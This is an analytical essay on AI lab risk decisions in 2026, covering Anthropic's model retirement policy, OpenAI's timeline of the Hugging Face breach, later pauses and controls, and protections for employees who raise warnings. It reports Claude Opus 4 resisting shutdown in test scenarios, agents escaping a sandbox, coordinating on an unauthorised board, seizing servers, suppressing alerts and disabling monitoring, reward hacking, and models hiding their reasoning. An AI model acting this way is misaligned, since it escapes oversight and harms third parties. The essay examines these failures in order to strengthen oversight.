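That November, Anthropic published commitments on retiring models. It will keep the weights of every publicly released model for at least as long as the company exists. Before retiring a model, Anthropic will also interview it about its development and use, and record any preferences it expresses about future models. The company doesn't promise to act on those preferences. Nor does it promise to keep old models available to customers, because the cost of running them rises roughly in proportion to their number.

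The company gave four reasons for thinking that retirement has costs:

- Some users value the character of a particular model and lose something when it goes.
- Researchers can still learn from old models.
- Models might have experiences or interests that matter morally, a question known as model welfare. Anthropic describes this as speculative.
- A model might act dangerously to avoid replacement. In fictional test scenarios, Claude Opus 4 argued for its own survival when it faced being shut down, and in some cases resorted to harmful actions when the scenario left it no other way.

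The last of these is a direct argument about risk. If training has made a model likely to resist deletion, a credible promise not to delete it might remove one trigger for that behaviour. Nobody has shown how much difference such a promise makes, and the model could still resist being retrained or taken out of use.

Anthropic tried the interview on Claude Sonnet 3.6 before retiring it. The model's answers were mostly neutral about its retirement but included a request for more support for users who had come to value particular models. Anthropic then published guidance for those users. The answers are weak evidence of what the model wants, if it wants anything, because Anthropic's training shaped how the model talks about itself.

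Anthropic retired Claude Opus 3 in January 2026 but kept it available to paying subscribers and set up a newsletter for essays that the model writes. Staff may have done this out of fondness, as the model had many admirers. They could equally have been motivated by moral caution, service to loyal customers or good publicity, and Anthropic's stated reasons don't show which mattered most.

Keeping the weights should make it slightly easier to withdraw a model quickly, because the lab can study the problem and restore the model later if the alarm proves false. But the lab also has to protect a growing collection of old weights from theft. Some staff could also be slower to withdraw a model if they believe retirement harms it. This hardly mattered with Opus 3, since newer models had long overtaken it and keeping it in use added little danger. Anthropic would face a harder choice if a model turned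 out to be unsafe at the height of its popularity.

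## What did the incidents and pauses of 2026 show about the risks labs accept?

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well two of its models could hack, including a research prototype it never meant to release. It had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability, and relied on an isolated test environment to keep them off the internet. Hundreds of agents running on these models escaped this environment, shared what they had found with one another and broke into Hugging Face.

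OpenAI later published a dated account of what its staff saw and did in the weeks before the breach. Outsiders can follow the decisions one by one, as they can with Challenger. But OpenAI wrote the account itself, and nobody had to testify under oath.

### From the first warning to the breach

The dates in the table come from OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI's staff knew | What happened next |
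|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team had seen an agent using an unauthorised message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | Training and testing continued |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool had flagged odd network activity, which responders traced to a hacking test and the message board | On-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop |
| 5 July | After a server crashed, responders found that agents had taken administrator-level control of it | Staff took the server offline and began to close the route the agents had used |
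| 7 July | Staff had rebuilt the server and told the software's maker about the flaw | The hacking tests resumed |
| 17 July | Hugging Face had announced the day before that someone had broken in | OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
| 19–20 July | A new alert led staff to stolen Hugging Face credentials | OpenAI stopped the tests and told Hugging Face |

Agents were back on the internet on 8 July, a day after the tests resumed, and the main attack ran from 11 to 13 July. OpenAI began to stop the tests on 19 July, 54 days after agents first got online by exploiting its software. Staff could have stopped the tests in late May, on 27 June, or when they found the compromised server in July.

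### Had staff got used to the warnings?

If Vaughan's theory of the normalisation of deviance explains the breach, staff had gradually got used to agents misbehaving. Some of the evidence fits, since reward hacking, in which a model finds an unintended way to score well, is a familiar problem in training. OpenAI says it fights this constantly and has patched the vast majority of cases it has seen (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). People who routinely patch cheating can easily treat one more case as maintenance, as NASA did with foam damage.

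According to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, OpenAI's training also sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting their own environment, which unintentionally reinforced the behaviour its staff were trying to fix.

A hacking test also makes warnings harder to interpret. Newport, in *Did OpenAI's new model go rogue?*, pointed out that such systems are designed to get round restrictions and break into servers. Suppose one test run in 100 escapes, and every escape sets off an alarm. If the alarm also goes off in half of the harmless runs, it raises the chance of an escape only from 1% to 2%. If it goes off in just one harmless run in 100, the chance rises to about 50%. These invented figures suggest why someone on call might not worry about an alert from a hacking test. But the responders on 27 June had more evidence than an alert, because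 they had traced the activity to a message board that nobody had given the agents.

The timing fits less well. NASA's managers had more than four years to get used to damaged joints, and they recorded their acceptance in waivers and reviews. At OpenAI, 46 days passed between the first of these escapes onto the internet and the main attack. OpenAI's account records only one explicit decision to tolerate the behaviour, on 27 June, which is not enough to establish a pattern.

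### Warnings that did not reach the people in charge

The failure to get information to the right people explains more. OpenAI says the leaders who handled the 5 July incident did not know about the message board or what the agents' communication meant. But one team had seen the board in late May, and responders had traced suspicious activity to it on 27 June, before the leaders let the tests resume.

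If each of those two discoveries had a 90% chance of reaching the leaders, there was only a 1% chance that neither would. If each had a 50% chance, there was a 25% chance that neither would. The fact that neither did is therefore a strong hint that OpenAI's internal reporting was unreliable, although this calculation assumes the two failures were independent, and they may not have been.

How OpenAI classified the problem probably mattered too. Staff opened a security incident on 5 July, and security engineers did their job by finding out how the intruder got in and closing the hole. But the "intruder" was a set of models that OpenAI was still training. *What Happened*, by thezvi, criticises the company for patching the server and continuing to train models that had learned to use the message board. OpenAI's report confirms that agents trained during that period built a new board on 8 July.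 A safety researcher at the meeting might have asked what the models had learned, which rebuilding a server could not fix.

OpenAI accepts part of this criticism. It says such behaviour doesn't always fit its usual categories of safety and security incidents and can take several specialist teams to deal with. Warnings at OpenAI may have got lost between departments, whereas at NASA they got shorter as they moved up through management.

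OpenAI says the board and its significance "were not apparent to" the leaders responsible. That could mean that nobody told them or, less flatteringly, that somebody did and they didn't see why it mattered. Better reporting rules would fix only the first problem.

### How much is hindsight?

The staff had some reason to think they had dealt with the problem, though the warnings look obvious in hindsight. They had closed the route that agents had used to take over the server, and even the software's maker did not know about the flaws that agents exploited next. OpenAI calls the attack the first known case of a group of automated agents acting offensively without authorisation, so the staff had no precedent to compare it with.

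Thin staffing may also have contributed, though this is only a guess. The alert of 27 June came on a Saturday, and 5 July was the Sunday of the Independence Day weekend.

Before OpenAI disclosed the earlier warnings, two outside experts used fairly mild words. Newport blamed "sloppiness", and Woodward told Scientific American that letting the agent get so far was "probably slightly reckless in some ways". Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), published after the disclosure, is harsher and describes signs that the company "missed and failed to act on".

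OpenAI conceded in its technical report that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), released the same day, it said the same signals "should have" done so, which admits a failure and not just that a better outcome was possible.

The restart of 7 July is the hardest decision to defend, given what staff knew at the time. Suppose, using invented figures, that holding the tests for two more weeks would have cost $2 million and that a breach like this one costs everyone involved $200 million in total. Waiting would then have been worthwhile if it cut the probability of a breach by more than 1 percentage point. Staff had reason to wait because they had just learned that agents had taken control of a server, and no customer was waiting for the research prototype.

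A two-week pause would have achieved little unless OpenAI had used it to look for other ways out or to watch the agents more closely. The company already used software to check models' written reasoning for signs of trouble in many training runs and most internal coding work, but not in these tests. It says the current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. The alert would have helped only if someone had acted on it, and nobody acted on 27 June.

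Switching off safeguards in a capability test is reasonable, because otherwise the test measures the safeguards. Leaving the monitoring off is much harder to justify, because monitoring an agent without intervening doesn't have to make it worse at hacking.

### What OpenAI has not explained

In its account, OpenAI says what the on-call staff concluded on 27 June but not why. It also doesn't say whether the team that saw the forbidden internet access in May reported it, or who approved the restart on 7 July and on what evidence. These facts would best distinguish a habit of tolerating risk from a breakdown in communication. The company says it is still reviewing the practices that shaped its response.

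The independent investigation doesn't fill the gap. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, received about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning, but OpenAI asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July, according to Forlini. That window leaves out the May sightings, the decision of 27 June, the discovery of 5 July and the events of 19 July, when agents gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters.

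Obsolete's *The AI race was already out of control* objects particularly to the last omission and calls the takeover the most worrying event known so far. It attributes the takeover to a swarm that included Astra, OpenAI's next flagship model. OpenAI says the agents ran on a different model from the same family, with different final training.

Obsolete also links OpenAI's "incredibly reckless decisions" to its having fallen behind Anthropic. That would fit March and Shapira's finding that managers take more risks when they are behind a target. But the link is a commentator's inference, and the published record doesn't show that anyone mentioned a rival or a launch date when they let the tests continue. Pressure may equally have made it a habit among staff to let tests keep running.

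Future outside reviewers may also struggle to find out why someone ignored an alert, even if they learn a great deal about the model. According to HeadTopics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, none of the four organisations that signed agreements with OpenAI in November can read its internal Slack messages. If an employee contacts Apollo Research, one of the four, without prior approval, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

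### Eighty losses of control

On 16 November 2026 California sued OpenAI. The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the breach was the predictable result of a culture that "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability". It also alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies and kept testing despite evidence that its safeguards were too weak.

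These are allegations, and a plaintiff chooses facts that help its case. OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singled it out over a challenge that every major lab had identified, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. The complaint's general claims add little to what OpenAI's own timeline shows about the company's culture.

OpenAI told the Attorney General's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, which is a new figure. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* cautions that the company reported these cases itself and that they are not 80 confirmed cyberattacks, and some could be trivial.

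Even so, with 80 losses of control, staff could judge each case sensibly and still end up with a disaster. If each carried a 1% chance of a serious breach, staff who let one pass would be right 99 times out of 100, but the chance of at least one serious breach across all 80 would be about 55%. If many of the 80 came before July and staff let them pass, the evidence of normalised deviance would also be much stronger.

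The threat of penalties would not have changed the calculation much. California is asking for $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If a court counted each of the 80 cases as one violation by each of the two named defendants, the total would be $400,000, which is trivial for a company of OpenAI's size. A court could count violations differently, and the state also wants OpenAI to give up profits and change its practices, which could cost far more.

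### Stricter about products than about tests

The breach came from OpenAI's internal testing, not from a decision to release a model. When OpenAI later repeated its hacking tests with the instructions and surrounding software that ChatGPT's customers get, the models' tendency to attack infrastructure could fall by a factor of more than 100. The company used these protections in its products but ran the same kind of model internally without them. Judging by its actions, it therefore seems to have accepted much more risk in research than in releases, although outside companies bore part of the risk in both cases.

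A lab has to find out what a model can do before it can decide on safeguards, and OpenAI thought its test environment was secure, so this isn't simply hypocrisy. But OpenAI relied heavily on its one belief that the environment was secure. Its report now recommends several independent defences against each danger and warns against assuming that any one of them is fully robust.

The law also treats products and research differently. According to The Next Web, European rules require developers to report serious incidents with the riskiest general-purpose models, but only once a model is on the market. The OpenAI prototype that did most of the damage was never on the market.

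OpenAI's own framework is less clear-cut, because it covers powerful agents that only staff will use. In July, *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has...* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the models might have entered a risk category in which company policy called for drastic action, which at the Critical level means halting development. But OpenAI itself judges whether a model has reached that level, and hacking tests are one of the main ways to find out, so it had to run a dangerous test before it could know whether the test was too dangerous to run.

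### What the labs stopped, and when

OpenAI repeatedly stopped valuable work in the second half of 2026, which is some evidence against the claim that it lacked caution. Anthropic also delayed work.

| Measure | Trigger | Length | Scope | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's summer pause | The Hugging Face breach | Two weeks, and longer for its largest planned run | Reinforcement learning (training by reward) on the latest models intended for release | "Significant", according to OpenAI, including delays to research |
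| OpenAI's September pause | A model in training got limited internet access | 11 days | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | Lost ground to competitors, according to OpenAI |
| Shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra | Tests showed it was less honest and more likely to exceed its instructions | OpenAI dropped the planned release | One model | Lost sales and work already done |
| Anthropic's delay | No incident, according to Anthropic | Six weeks | Pretraining (the first and broadest stage of training) of new frontier models | Probably later launches |

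OpenAI's summer pause came after the harm. The company connected its agents to the breach on 20 July. It reported shutting down all work with that family of models by 23 July, stopped training the prototype on 25 July, and found and shut down one more version on 29 July. The wider pause in training followed, and OpenAI's largest planned run was still on hold on 26 August. Meanwhile, the company moved staff to security and safety work.

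OpenAI also delayed Astra, which had not taken part in the attack on Hugging Face. thezvi thought the delay hurt OpenAI a lot. That makes it better evidence of a change in priorities than any statement of regret, because a company that only wanted to look careful could have done something less damaging to itself.

On 20 September, an OpenAI research model exploited a configuration error and contacted an outside chatbot. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* (2026), OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its strongest models for 11 days. It had continued work after a very similar incident in late May, when staff saw an agent on the internet without permission. Although the September escape did far less damage than the July breach, OpenAI halted far more than the run in which it happened.

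This is the best evidence that OpenAI learned something. In Tinsley and colleagues' terms, staff now treated a near miss as a disaster that almost happened, and they heard about it sooner. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* reports that an automated monitor caught the escape and training resumed on 1 October with the models cut off from the internet.

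By September, though, OpenAI was also under close outside scrutiny. Fifteen states had told it to preserve documents, and another quiet escape would have been much more embarrassing than the one in May. OpenAI may have paused because it had become less willing to accept risk, or because getting caught would now do it more harm. If the second reason was the main one, it might be less cautious once public attention moves elsewhere.

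OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra was different, because the company acted on worrying test results before any customer had used the model. In April 2025, it had launched the flattering update to GPT-4o even though some of its expert testers felt uneasy. But the decision to shelve Astra came after a summer of incidents, so it can't show what OpenAI would have done with the same results in the spring.

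### Proof before training

Because pauses are temporary, the rules that replace them matter more. On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that labs should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and conceded that they would be hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

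OpenAI's requirements of 18 November went further. According to The Insider, any task in which a model acts as an agent must now have an approved safety case. IT之家 reports that OpenAI expects the new process to slow its releases. These delays would affect every future model, whereas a pause affects only the work under way at the time.

OpenAI also built a central system called Control Room that can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds. The software that runs a model needs approval from Control Room before each answer, and does not get it if staff or a monitor have stopped the task. If Control Room breaks down, the models it covers cannot produce answers until it works again. OpenAI had applied this last rule to its frontier research by November and was extending it to the rest.

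A faster off switch would have saved almost no time in July, because eleven days passed between the agents' return to the internet and OpenAI's first move to stop the tests. OpenAI's new rule on the burden of proof matters more. When monitoring software raises one of its most severe alerts, staff now have 30 minutes to establish that it is false, and OpenAI expects them to pause the work if they can't. On 27 June the test carried on because nobody had shown that it needed to stop, but under the new rule the same doubt should lead staff to pause it.

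The 30-minute rule fails if a model can switch off its monitor, because nobody gets the alert that starts the 30 minutes. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026), OpenAI now monitors all internal uses in which a model has access to tools. But according to the California complaint, as quoted in Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), OpenAI disclosed in October that its internal agents had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring.

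ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that METR is to assess both monitoring and model behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, which will provide a partial outside check. Until METR publishes its findings, the evidence for the new safeguards is mainly OpenAI's own description of them. The safety case requirement also has an obvious weakness, since a lab in a hurry could approve poorly supported cases. Refusing a case and delaying an important run as a result would be more convincing evidence that the requirement works than any number of approvals.

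### A problem at one lab or at all of them?

OpenAI replied to California that every major lab has identified the same challenge. This is partly a defence and partly a serious point about cause. If agents escape from tests at labs that see themselves quite differently, then OpenAI's particular culture explains less than the conditions the labs share. All of them have to test models that improve quickly, and none can be sure in advance what their next model will be able to do.

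Labs with the same problem can handle it differently. To compare Anthropic, Google and Meta with OpenAI, outsiders would need the same dated facts about each incident: who noticed first, how long the news took to reach someone who could stop the work, and what that person stopped. A count of incidents alone would be misleading, because a lab that watches its agents closely will find more escapes than one that doesn't. OpenAI's timeline can't support a ranking, because it makes the company easier to criticise than a lab that publishes less.

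InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), citing TechCrunch, reports that Anthropic said it had decided on its six-week delay independently of any safety incidents. If that is right, Anthropic slowed down without waiting for one of its own models to cause trouble. But the claim also makes Anthropic look good, since it sees itself as the careful company, and the whole industry had watched what happened at OpenAI that year, which may have influenced the decision.

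The delay was probably expensive. At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic takes in roughly $7.8 billion in six weeks. If launching later lost it a twentieth of that, the delay would have cost about $390 million. The real figure could be much lower if the company used the time to prepare better training runs, or higher if a rival took its customers.

On 30 November, OpenAI argued for common standards so that a developer could be careful without losing ground to rivals, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). It said it had paused in September without knowing whether other labs applied comparable standards. Because OpenAI wants such rules, it has a reason to stress the disadvantages of pausing alone. But it paused twice in three months without any agreement that its rivals would do the same. This weakens the claim that competition makes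 pausing impossible, at least for a few weeks and after something has already gone wrong.

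## Can employees stop or slow a risky decision?

A lab's staff usually see a danger before its executives do, and long before any outsider. At OpenAI, one team had seen agents using an unauthorised message board weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, but the leaders who let the tests resume did not know this. A warning can change a decision only if someone gives it, it reaches a person who can stop the work, and that person acts on it.

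### Why people keep quiet

In the 1990s Amy Edmondson, a Harvard researcher who studies teams, compared drug errors in eight hospital units. Units whose nurses thought well of their manager and their team had more recorded errors, the opposite of what she expected. The highest rate was about ten times the lowest. A second researcher, who had seen neither the error counts nor the survey answers, then ranked the units by how freely staff talked about mistakes. His ranking closely matched the error rates. Edmondson concluded that nurses in the better units probably reported more of their mistakes rather than making more. She could not prove this because she had only eight units and no count of unreported errors.

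Frances Milliken, Elizabeth Morrison and Patricia Hewlin (2003) interviewed 40 employees about what they didn't tell their bosses, and 85% recalled an important concern they had felt unable to raise. The most common reason was fear that others would see them negatively, for example as troublemakers. Some worried about damaging a relationship, and about a quarter thought that speaking up would change nothing. Even if a lab promises not to punish staff for raising concerns, they may therefore stay silent if they have seen earlier warnings ignored.

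Fear of speaking up makes silence hard to interpret. Suppose a project has a 10% chance of a serious fault. In a lab where somebody would report such a fault 90% of the time, hearing nothing lowers the chance to about 1%. If fear cuts the reporting rate to 20%, hearing nothing lowers it only to about 8%. Executives then learn little from a month without reports, though they may find it just as reassuring.

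Fear isn't the only reason for silence. People may assume that a colleague has already reported the problem, or not realise that it matters.

### How pilots came to report their own mistakes

In December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington's Dulles airport descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly escaped. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached TWA.

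The Federal Aviation Administration responded with a reporting scheme, but pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences. In 1976 NASA took over collecting the reports, and it still runs the system, now called the Aviation Safety Reporting System. A pilot or controller describes what went wrong. NASA's analysts may phone the reporter for details, then remove the reporter's name and send back the identifying slip. The regulator waives the penalty for a violation if the person reported it within ten days, did not act deliberately, committed no crime, caused no accident and had a clean record for the previous five years.

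These rules are an example of just culture, in which people can report honest mistakes without punishment but are still held responsible for reckless acts. NASA now receives roughly 100,000 reports a year. It cautions that the reports can't be used to measure how often an event happens, because nobody knows how many people don't report.

An AI lab could copy the promise of leniency fairly easily, but it would have a harder time copying NASA's independence, since NASA neither employs nor licenses the pilots. A lab's own hotline belongs to the company whose decision the caller is questioning. An outside body would have to handle trade secrets, because a useful report about a model may reveal how the model works.

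### Resignations and exit agreements in 2024

The economist Albert Hirschman (1970) distinguished two responses to a failing organisation, leaving ("exit") and complaining ("voice"). A public resignation combines them, but the company then has one fewer internal critic.

Jan Leike resigned from OpenAI in May 2024. Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* quotes him as saying that his team on long-term risks had been "struggling for compute" and that he had disagreed with leaders about priorities for some time. OpenAI closed the team. On 28 May, eleven days after Leike published his criticism, it announced the board's Safety and Security Committee, which still reviews release decisions. Leike joined Anthropic the same day. Public criticism may well have hastened the committee's creation, but OpenAI has not said so, and Altman himself sat on the committee until September.

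That month Vox reported that OpenAI had asked departing staff to promise never to criticise the company, and that anyone who refused could lose vested equity (shares they had already earned). Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher, refused. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) puts the amount he risked at nearly $2 million. Altman said he was embarrassed and had not known about the provision, but Vox then published company documents that contained it and bore his signature. OpenAI released most former employees from the promise and said it would not take back anyone's equity. In July Anthropic admitted that some of its severance agreements had contained similar promises and said it would not enforce them.

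Until then, silence from former OpenAI staff was very weak evidence that they approved of the company, because many of them stood to lose a great deal of money by speaking out.

In June 2024 Kokotajlo and twelve other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked labs for four things:

- no agreements that forbid criticism about risk
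- an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and an independent expert body
- a culture that allows open criticism
- no retaliation against people who make confidential information public after other routes have failed

Thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed the 2024 open letter "A Right to Warn about Advanced AI". Six withheld their names, including all four who still worked at OpenAI. The letter's first request, that labs not use agreements to bar criticism about risks, has been the easiest for labs to accept. Its last request is that labs not retaliate against employees who publicly share confidential information about risks after other routes have failed. This would let an employee decide when those routes had failed, which no company with valuable secrets will readily allow.

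Appealing to officials has produced a more concrete result. In April 2025 ten former OpenAI workers, backed by several Nobel Prize winners, asked the attorneys general of California and Delaware to block the company's plan to move control from its non-profit to a for-profit business, as ABC News' *Ex-OpenAI workers ask AGs to block for-profit conversion of ChatGPT maker* reports. The following month OpenAI said the non-profit would stay in control. Labour leaders and charities were pressing the same officials, so the result can't be credited to the former staff alone. But the attorneys general, unlike the readers of an open letter, had the legal power to obstruct the restructuring.

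### A petition, a resignation and a leak in 2026

In July 2026, after the Hugging Face breach, staff at the leading AI companies signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". They wanted governments to slow the development of the most advanced AI so that safety research could catch up. Jasmine Wang, then a safety researcher at OpenAI, put the number of signatories at 1,386 and guessed that this was roughly 8 to 10% of all frontier lab employees, which implies a total workforce of about 14,000 to 17,000. thezvi quotes her post in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*.

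The 2026 letter had far less immediate effect than the one that brought Altman back in November 2023. Nearly everyone at a single company signed the 2023 letter, and they threatened to leave within days. The 2026 signatories were a minority spread across several companies, and they asked governments to act rather than threatening to stop work.

On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, publicly resigned and accused OpenAI and Anthropic of "gambling with our lives". His colleagues were not surprised. One wrote that he had taken "the group chat public", according to The Irish Times. Several people still working at labs then spoke out under their own names. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, put the chance that AI would kill all humans within a decade at more than 10%. Employees' silence can end quickly because each person who speaks out makes it less risky for the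 next.

Four days after Coxon resigned, Amodei published his call to slow down, and Altman soon agreed. The resignation may have prompted this, since executives had not responded the same way to the July letter. But METR had also just published its findings on the breach, and Amodei may have begun his essay before Coxon left. OpenAI's September pause and its decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra both had other recorded triggers. Staff protest is not given as a cause of either decision in any public account, though managers who knew their staff were alarmed may have found it easier to stop.

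Employees have also gone to journalists. In November Axios reported that people inside OpenAI and Anthropic were worried about unreleased models that hid their reasoning or gave explanations designed to satisfy human monitors. According to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn*, Axios had more than two dozen sources, and some described tests in which the systems were difficult or impossible to control. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models* adds that some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop.

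OpenAI replied that its new safety requirements could slow releases. Anthropic said it might hold a model back "even when it costs us", and it had delayed the pretraining of a recent model to strengthen security, according to Business Today's *'Stop training new models'*. The Axios report is good evidence of serious alarm at both companies. It can't show how common the alarm was, because its two dozen unnamed sources are a tiny share of the workforce, and readers can't check which of them had seen the tests firsthand.

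### Three dismissals at OpenAI

OpenAI dismissed Wang and two other safety researchers, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, on 1 October 2026, according to Free Press Journal. Korbak had been the company's main technical contact for the outside investigation of the Hugging Face breach. Balesni had been campaigning for labs to keep models' chains of thought readable. A chain of thought is the reasoning a model writes out before it answers, and monitoring software depends on it to catch bad behaviour.

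Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, which carries Wall Street Journal reporting, traces the dismissals to a news story. On 1 September The Information, a technology news site, claimed that OpenAI's Astra model used a new technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI began looking for a leak. Balesni says investigators named Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher who had worked on the outside investigation, as the suspected leaker. Security staff asked the three employees to unlock their personal phones, and saw that some had set their Signal messages to Greenblatt to disappear. A week later OpenAI dismissed all three.

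The two sides explain the dismissals very differently.

| Point | OpenAI's account | The researchers' account |
|---|---|---|
| Reason for dismissal | They broke clear policies on sensitive information, more than once | The stated reasons were a pretext, and their safety work was the real one |
| Contact with outside groups | The mishandling went beyond work with an outside evaluator | Korbak says talking to METR was his job; Balesni says he had permission and removed company secrets |
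| Use of Signal | The company had not approved it, but it was not the only reason | Korbak calls disappearing messages a normal security practice |
| An executive's inbox | The company had no problem with the access itself | Wang says OpenAI gave this as its reason, and that she opened a sensitive email by mistake and reported it |
| Effect on other staff | OpenAI has never dismissed anyone for raising concerns | Former colleagues are now afraid to speak |

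Both sides agree that the three researchers had argued openly for more caution and that OpenAI investigated them before dismissing them. The researchers then wrote a letter asking OpenAI to bring in outside evaluators, keep models monitorable and protect open discussion. Both sides agree that OpenAI supports these recommendations.

Outsiders don't know what information OpenAI believes the researchers mishandled. In a statement reproduced by Financial Express, OpenAI alleged a "significant breach of trust" beyond anything in the researchers' letter but did not say what it was. Korbak wrote that OpenAI gave him its reason orally but not in writing, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). Employers often have legal reasons to say little about a dismissal, but a vague charge is very hard to rebut. The deleted messages aren't evidence for either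 side, since they could have contained secrets or nothing of interest. The three researchers and Greenblatt all deny leaking to The Information.

All three people OpenAI dismissed were critics, but this is weaker evidence of retaliation than it seems. If a tenth of the staff were open critics, the chance that three people picked at random would all be critics is 1 in 1,000. But OpenAI did not pick at random, and researchers who work closely with outside safety groups are both more likely to be critics and have more chances to break confidentiality rules. It would help to know whether OpenAI had dismissed loyal employees for the same conduct, but it has not published that information.

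OpenAI has faced earlier disputes of this kind. It dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner in 2024 over an alleged leak, and he said he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers. In January 2026, according to Sayidali and colleagues, OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company said she had discriminated against a male colleague, which she denied. A series of disputed dismissals justifies an independent inquiry, but it doesn't prove that any one of them was retaliation.

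The dismissals could frighten other staff even if they were justified. Staff saw three colleagues who dealt with outside evaluators lose their jobs and could not tell which act had led to the dismissals. Korbak says former colleagues have told him that they are now afraid to raise concerns. He has an interest in saying so, but the fear he describes is what one would expect from Milliken and colleagues' interviews. In its statement, OpenAI promises to be "extremely forgiving" of good-faith mistakes. This sounds like aviation's "just culture", but pilots can read the conditions for leniency before they report anything.

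The researchers asked OpenAI for written rules on working with outside groups. Anthropic had just adopted a fairly simple policy that staff should share information with METR except in listed categories such as model architectures. The researchers worried that OpenAI would use the dismissals to drop METR, but it signed an agreement with METR in November. However, OpenAI's agreement with Apollo Research prevents employees from warning Apollo confidentially, because Apollo must involve OpenAI if an employee contacts it without approval.

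### What the law protects

California's Senate Bill 53 has been in force since 1 January 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Worker protection regulation in Act on frontier artificial intelligence models*. The law bars developers of frontier models from punishing certain employees for reporting a breach of the law, or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, to the authorities or the right people inside the company.

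Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel, which an employee can use on a good-faith belief, according to CalMatters. Under the duties described in Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025), the company must tell staff about their rights every year, update the person who made the report every month, and give officers and directors a summary every quarter.

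The quarterly summary could get a warning past the managers who had dismissed it, but it would often come too late. Only 46 days passed between the first escape in OpenAI's hacking tests and the main attack on Hugging Face. The act also doesn't require a lab to pause its work while it investigates a report.

Luskin (2025), in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, identifies several gaps:

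- The act covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. It leaves out contractors, outside auditors and most other staff.
- A catastrophic risk must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.
- A successful plaintiff can recover legal fees, but the act does not spell out back pay or damages.

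*California SB 53 September 2025* (AGORA, 2025) requires large developers to comply with their own safety frameworks, so an employee who reports a broken framework doesn't have to meet the high threshold of foreseeing 50 deaths. Its definition of a critical safety incident also includes a case that Luskin's list omits, in which a model deceives its developer to get round monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. Staff who work on monitoring, as Balesni and Korbak did, would therefore have a good argument that the act covers them.

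The act might still not protect them. METR and Redwood Research are private groups, so talking to them is neither a report to the authorities nor an internal complaint. Warnings to OpenAI's managers might count if they concerned a catastrophic danger or a breach of the act. California's general whistleblower law protects a wider range of employees, but only for reporting suspected breaches of law. Under that law, once an employee shows that a protected report contributed to a dismissal, the employer must show by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway.

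Federal law is patchier. Sayidali and colleagues note that the main federal whistleblower act covers government employees, while protections for private workers mostly concern particular kinds of wrongdoing. It is unclear whether any federal law would have protected an OpenAI employee who foresaw the Hugging Face breach and warned a federal agency. Anthropic's staff gained one protection when the company listed its shares in November, because the Sarbanes-Oxley Act covers employees of public companies who report suspected fraud against shareholders. That would protect a researcher who reported a suspicion that Anthropic had lied to investors about safety, but not one who warned that an honestly described model was too dangerous.

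The proposed federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act would protect current and former employees and contractors who report a substantial and specific danger to the public, even if no one has broken the law. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it in May 2025 and tried to speed it through the Senate in September 2026. It was still pending in November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026).

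Even the best of these laws mainly helps employees after they have lost something, and an award of back pay two years later does not delay a model's release. Legal protection could still affect a release indirectly if it makes staff more willing to speak up while there is time to act.

### Who speaks and who stays silent

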